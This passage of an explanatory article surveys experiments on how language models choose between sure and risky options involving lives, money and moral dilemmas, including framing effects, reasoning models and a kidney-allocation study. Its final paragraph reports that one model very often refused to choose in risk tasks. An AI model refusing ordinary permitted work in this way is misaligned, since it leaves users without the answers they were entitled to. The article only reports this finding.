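This is good evidence that the curve helps training, but not that it helps because it describes human psychology. Ethayarajh and colleagues offer the alternative explanation that the flat ends of the curve make training ignore examples that are very hard to fit, many of which may be mislabeled. The default setting also has no loss aversion. The researchers usually got the best results by giving good answers 1 to 1.5 times as much total weight as bad ones, whereas in the 1992 estimates for money, losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains.

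Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and KTO can give different results when raters disagree. Suppose 53% of raters favour advice to gamble and 47% favour advice to take the sure option on the same question. With β at 0.1, a model trained optimally under DPO will still recommend the sure option more often if it was over 3.3 times as likely to recommend it as the gamble before training. KTO with default weights pushes the model towards the majority's answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

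Gains and losses in KTO are changes in how likely a model is to write a piece of text, so the method does not describe how people value lives. Ethayarajh and colleagues also say that a curve estimated from gambles over money almost certainly differs from the way people judge text. A model trained with KTO could value every life equally if raters marked such answers as good. If raters approved of the sure option under the gain wording and the gamble under the loss wording, KTO would train the model to reverse its advice with the wording too.

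## Tests of language models on choices about lives

A language model trained on human writing and human ratings might choose between rescue programmes much as people do, or it might calculate the expected number of survivors and choose on that basis. Experimenters have found both kinds of behaviour, though most evidence of models choosing by expected value comes from gambles over money.

The most detailed test with lives at stake is Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*. They collected 11,519 choices from six models released in 2024 and 2025, all answering without first writing out their reasoning. In one scenario, an outbreak threatens 600 people. The other scenarios threaten a $600,000 reserve fund, 600 pieces of city equipment or 600 hectares of forest. The sure option always saves a third, and the gamble saves everything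 or nothing.

Each topic appeared in both wordings. The table pools the four topics and shows how often each model took the sure option when it had nothing else to read. The last column gives the gap when the model could first open up to four cards with further details.

| Model | Gain wording | Loss wording | Gap in points | Gap with four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
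| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |

Even the smallest gap without cards is larger than the 22 points typical of people. But repeated runs of one model are more like one person answering many times than like a crowd. One person who always reversed would show a gap of 100 points, while the many people in a crowd who never reverse lower its average.

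The models could open up to two, three or four of seven cards on topics such as cost, timing and side effects. In 17 of the 18 combinations of model and card limit, the gap was smaller than without cards. It was reliably below 10 points in only two of them.

Better information may not have caused the drop. Most of the cards count against the gamble, and the models mostly opened the two that repeat its risks. In the outbreak, for example, the cards say that the gamble's effect comes two weeks late and that its side effects are unknown. The models already took the sure option nearly every time under the gain wording, so making the gamble less attractive for any reason would narrow the gap. The prompt also changed from a single question to two steps.

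### The outbreak and the other scenarios

Chandramouli and Gernand report separate figures for each topic only for the runs with cards. The gaps below are calculated from those figures, in percentage points, with all card limits combined.

| Model | Outbreak | Equipment | Fund | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 27 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 33 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 16 | 7 | −1 | 3 |
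| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 19 | 2 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49 | 47 | 12 | 31 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53 | 40 | 79 | 42 |

The equipment scenario is the fairest comparison with the outbreak, because the gamble has a one-in-three chance of success in both. In the fund and forest scenarios, the chance is "between 10% and 50%". At the midpoint of 30%, the gamble saves slightly less on average than the sure option.

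With GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, wording had a large effect on choices about people and almost none on choices about equipment, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, it affected both kinds of choice about equally.

The difference between topics may arise because the outbreak scenario resembles a problem printed in many textbooks, or because of the word "die". Chandramouli and Gernand tested neither explanation. The incomplete description of the sure option caused most of the effect in DeKay's experiment with people, but it can't explain the difference between topics because all four scenarios have it.

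### What the students can show

Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the scenarios to 198 students at Pennsylvania State University, who could open up to four cards, one at a time. Students who opened at most one card chose the sure option in 69% of choices under the gain wording and 49% under the loss wording. When students opened all four, they chose it in 67% and 61% of choices, with no clear difference between the wordings.

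This looks like the pattern in the models, but the design can't establish that cards reduce framing effects in people. The students always read about the outbreak and the fund first, and only as gains, so none of them read that 400 people would die. They always read about the equipment and the forest last, and only as losses. The 19-point gap could therefore come from wording, topic or order.

The students also decided how many cards to open. They opened all four in 54% of the earlier choices and 34% of the later ones, so some of those who opened few may have been tired.

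### Reasoning models and money

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer, behave differently, at least with money. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave three pairs of money gambles to 20 models and 360 Americans. The leading models fell into two groups. Choices by GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.86 or more with the choices that maximise the expected payoff. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 0.14 for people.

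Ge and colleagues report that reasoning models responded similarly to the gain and loss versions of a gamble, while conversational models responded very differently to the two. People responded more like the reasoning models, which surprised the researchers.

The way they measured consistency may explain the surprise. Their formula compares how often a chooser picks an option under gains with how often the chooser rejects it under losses. Someone who always accepts a sure gain and always rejects a sure loss gets a perfect score, even though this is the reversal prospect theory predicts. The close match between reasoning models' choices and expected payoffs is better evidence that these models ignore wording, since wording doesn't affect a chooser who only compares averages.

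Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found a similar difference within individual models when they switched written reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, a small Qwen3 model deciding whether to take a gamble over dollars almost always chose the option with the higher expected value. Its fitted value and probability-weighting curves were both close to straight lines.

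Some of their questions concerned lives, but these don't measure a risk attitude. Several were about whether it is better to lie to save someone's life or to tell the truth and let the person die. In one printed example, the model had to choose between saving one life for certain and a gamble with a 25% chance of saving five people and a 75% chance of saving three. The gamble saves more people whatever happens, so no degree of caution about lives could justify refusing it.

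When Tak and colleagues told the model to act as a frightened person, it chose to save one person even though it had calculated that the gamble would save 3.5 on average. When they told it to act angry, it chose the gamble. These are single examples, but a model playing a frightened person also almost never gambled in the experiments with money.

### When the expected values tie

In every choice in the experiment by Ge and colleagues, one option had a higher expected payoff than the other. In the disease problem, both options save the same number of people on average, so a model can't choose between them by comparing averages alone.

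Most language models seem to prefer a sure option to a gamble with the same expected value. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) covers nine models, eight of which gambled only 11% to 38% of the time when the expected values were equal. When the values differed, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3 Flash gambled on at least 94% of trials if the gamble had the higher expected value and on at most 10% if it had the lower.

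In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) tested some of the newest models in these experiments, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. In one task, a model chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a guaranteed amount from 5 to 15 tokens. The certainty equivalent rose from 7.6 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.3 for GPT-5.1 and 9.5 for GPT-5.6.

Mikaelson and colleagues treat a switching point of 9.5 tokens as perfect risk neutrality, although the gamble yields 10 on average. The sure amounts were whole numbers, so a model that prefers the gamble to a sure 9 tokens but takes a sure 10 over the gamble will appear to switch at about 9.5. GPT-5.6 therefore probably also breaks ties in favour of the sure option.

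If such a model treated lives like tokens, it would choose to save 200 people for certain under either wording of the disease problem, but it would gamble if the sure option saved 199. Testing it on the original problem alone would therefore make it look risk averse about lives. Nobody has yet run this test with a range of survivor numbers, so it is unknown whether the newest models are risk neutral about lives.

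Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of text, on the disease problem itself. They asked it 500 times under each wording. Jev chose the sure option every time under the gain wording and 97% of the time under the loss wording.

Jev's probabilities changed much more than its choices, so a developer who looked only at the choices would miss two shifts. On average, the loss wording raised the probability of the gamble by 34 percentage points, usually not enough to make it the most likely choice. In an edited version of the task, the loss wording lowered that probability by 11 points.

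A scenario's story can also affect which option a model chooses when all the options have equal expected value. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, wrote new scenarios about business, sport and military crises, each with three such options. All five models he tested, including the reasoning model o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning switched on, took far more risk in a championship game when their team was behind than when the score was level. In a scenario about changing jobs, they took less risk when facing a loss. When he replaced the stories with bare symbols, the effect disappeared in the two models he retested, GPT-4o and o3.

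Payne's results show that reasoning models respond to context, but those results aren't clear evidence of a framing effect. A team that is 15 points behind with two minutes left is in a different situation from one that is level, and a sensible coach would take more risk when behind.

### Advice and moral dilemmas

People often ask models whether to take a particular risky action. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 240 such scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights. One version of a scenario might give a 60% chance of success, and another version of the same scenario a 40% chance of not succeeding. The models answered yes, no or uncertain.

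Switching between the gain and loss wordings changed the answer in 32.4% of cases. Nearly all the changes were to or from "uncertain", and direct switches between yes and no were rare (0.6%). The most common change was from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording. The share of answers that changed ranged from 22% for Qwen3-VL to 63% for GPT-4o-mini, and was 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 33% for GPT-5.

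The loss wording made these models more cautious, while in the disease problem it makes models and people gamble. This is probably because the wording here applies only to the risky action, so mentioning failure makes that action look worse. In the disease problem, the loss wording also makes the sure option look bad by mentioning only deaths.

Reasoning models also changed their answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Ge and colleagues classify as one, did so in 33% of cases. Most of these scenarios don't specify how much each outcome is worth to the person asking, so a model can't choose an answer just by calculating expected value.

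In a follow-up with three models, Zhang and colleagues stated both probabilities in every prompt. The share of choices that changed with the wording fell from 34% to 7%, about the rate at which choices changed when the same prompt was repeated. Telling the models to work out the missing probability and ignore the wording reduced the share only to 23%. Complete descriptions also shrink the effect of wording in people.

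Models' answers to a moral question can also depend on how it is asked. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to 285 Americans and to models including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. In dilemmas that set costs and benefits against moral rules, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

In a second study, Cheung and colleagues found that every model except GPT-4o also leaned towards answering "no", while people did not. A model with this bias will advise against a rescue when asked whether to carry it out, but in favour of it when asked whether to hold back. The disease problem can't reveal either tendency, because the choice is between two programmes and doing nothing isn't an option.

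Smaller details of the prompt also matter. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral judgments. Chandramouli and Gernand shuffled the order of the options, but without cards, paraphrases that kept the numbers and the gain or loss wording still changed the gap by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model.

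### Offering a coin toss

*Who Gets the Kidney?* reports how nine models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose between two patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. Across 14 such pairs, people picked the less popular patient 17% of the time. The models with reported figures did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time.

When the experimenters added the option of flipping a coin, the models rarely took it. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most, though still much less than people did. Offering other ways to express indecision, such as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information", made little difference overall.

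Many people also dislike tossing a coin between patients, so the models may be exaggerating a human tendency. But people disagree about which patient to save, so most kinds of patient have some chance of being chosen. If many hospitals relied on one of these models, a patient with an unfavoured profile would be passed over at almost all of them.

The experimenters then trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. None of the models had used the coin before this training. Afterwards they used it often, but usually not in the same cases as the people. More than 60% of their coin tosses came where the person had picked a patient, and they failed to toss the coin in more than three quarters of the cases where the person had tossed it.

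### Where the wording effect comes from

Four influences could explain these results: human text, human ratings, memorised problems and training in reasoning. The experiments say most about the last two.

Memorised problems probably influence models' answers when lives are at stake. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o reacted strongly to wording only in the scenario that resembles the famous problem, at least after they were given cards to read. Jev's probabilities moved in the same direction as people's choices on the original problem, but in the opposite direction on the edited one. Jev also solved a well-known probability puzzle in all 500 attempts but failed an edited version in all 500.

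But memory can't explain the whole effect. Without cards, every model in Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment showed a gap of at least 23 points even in the half of the design that never mentions deaths.

Training in reasoning is the best-supported explanation of why some models stop reacting to wording. Ge and colleagues found that open models trained for mathematical reasoning consistently came closer to maximising expected payoff than versions of the same models without that training. Tak and colleagues got a similar change by switching on reasoning within one model, so part of the effect must come from working through the choice when answering. Neither result explains why models react to wording.

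Human text is a plausible source of the bias, and Payne argues that models pick it up along with the language. Human ratings could also produce it, because raters read the same words. Imperatrice and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Itzhak and colleagues that training models to follow instructions can strengthen some biases, including the preference for certainty. Ge and colleagues, however, found that training stages other than mathematical reasoning made little difference. Neither finding concerns choices about lives. To separate the two sources, an experimenter could give both wordings of a new rescue problem to the same model before and after it is trained on human ratings.

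### Whether risk neutrality about lives is a human value

A model that ranked rescue programmes only by expected survivors would rank them differently from most of DeKay's participants, who still preferred the sure option when he described both options completely. Many people believe on reflection that every life counts equally, and the model's ranking would match that moral view if one also accepts expected utility theory.

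The match could be accidental. According to Mikaelson and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol and several other new models treat a gamble as a set of numbers, whatever the payoff is, and give surprisingly little weight to legal or moral constraints. The equal worth of lives is a reason to count them linearly, but it is not a reason to count a person's money that way, and a model that applies the same rule to both has not learned this difference.

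The difference would appear in choices about fairness. Nearly everyone who faced Keller and Sarin's serum problem chose equal doses, which did not lower the expected number of survivors. A model that chose only by expected survivors would have no preference between equal and unequal doses, and would choose unequal doses if they raised the expected number even slightly.

It is also uncertain how far results about money carry over to medicine. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 100 people. The models rated how dangerous a situation was and then decided how cautiously to act. Their order from most cautious to boldest was the same in hospital triage as in investment. This suggests that a model's general caution carries over, but the triage task did not include a choice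 between a guaranteed number of survivors and a gamble.

Sun and colleagues also found that the models' risk attitudes covered a narrower range than people's. Officials who disagree about how much risk to take with lives could therefore get much the same advice from different models.

Not all newer models are risk neutral, however. Mikaelson and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 was more risk averse than the other leading models and more sensitive to what the choice was about. Claude Opus 5.5 was even more cautious and very often refused to choose.
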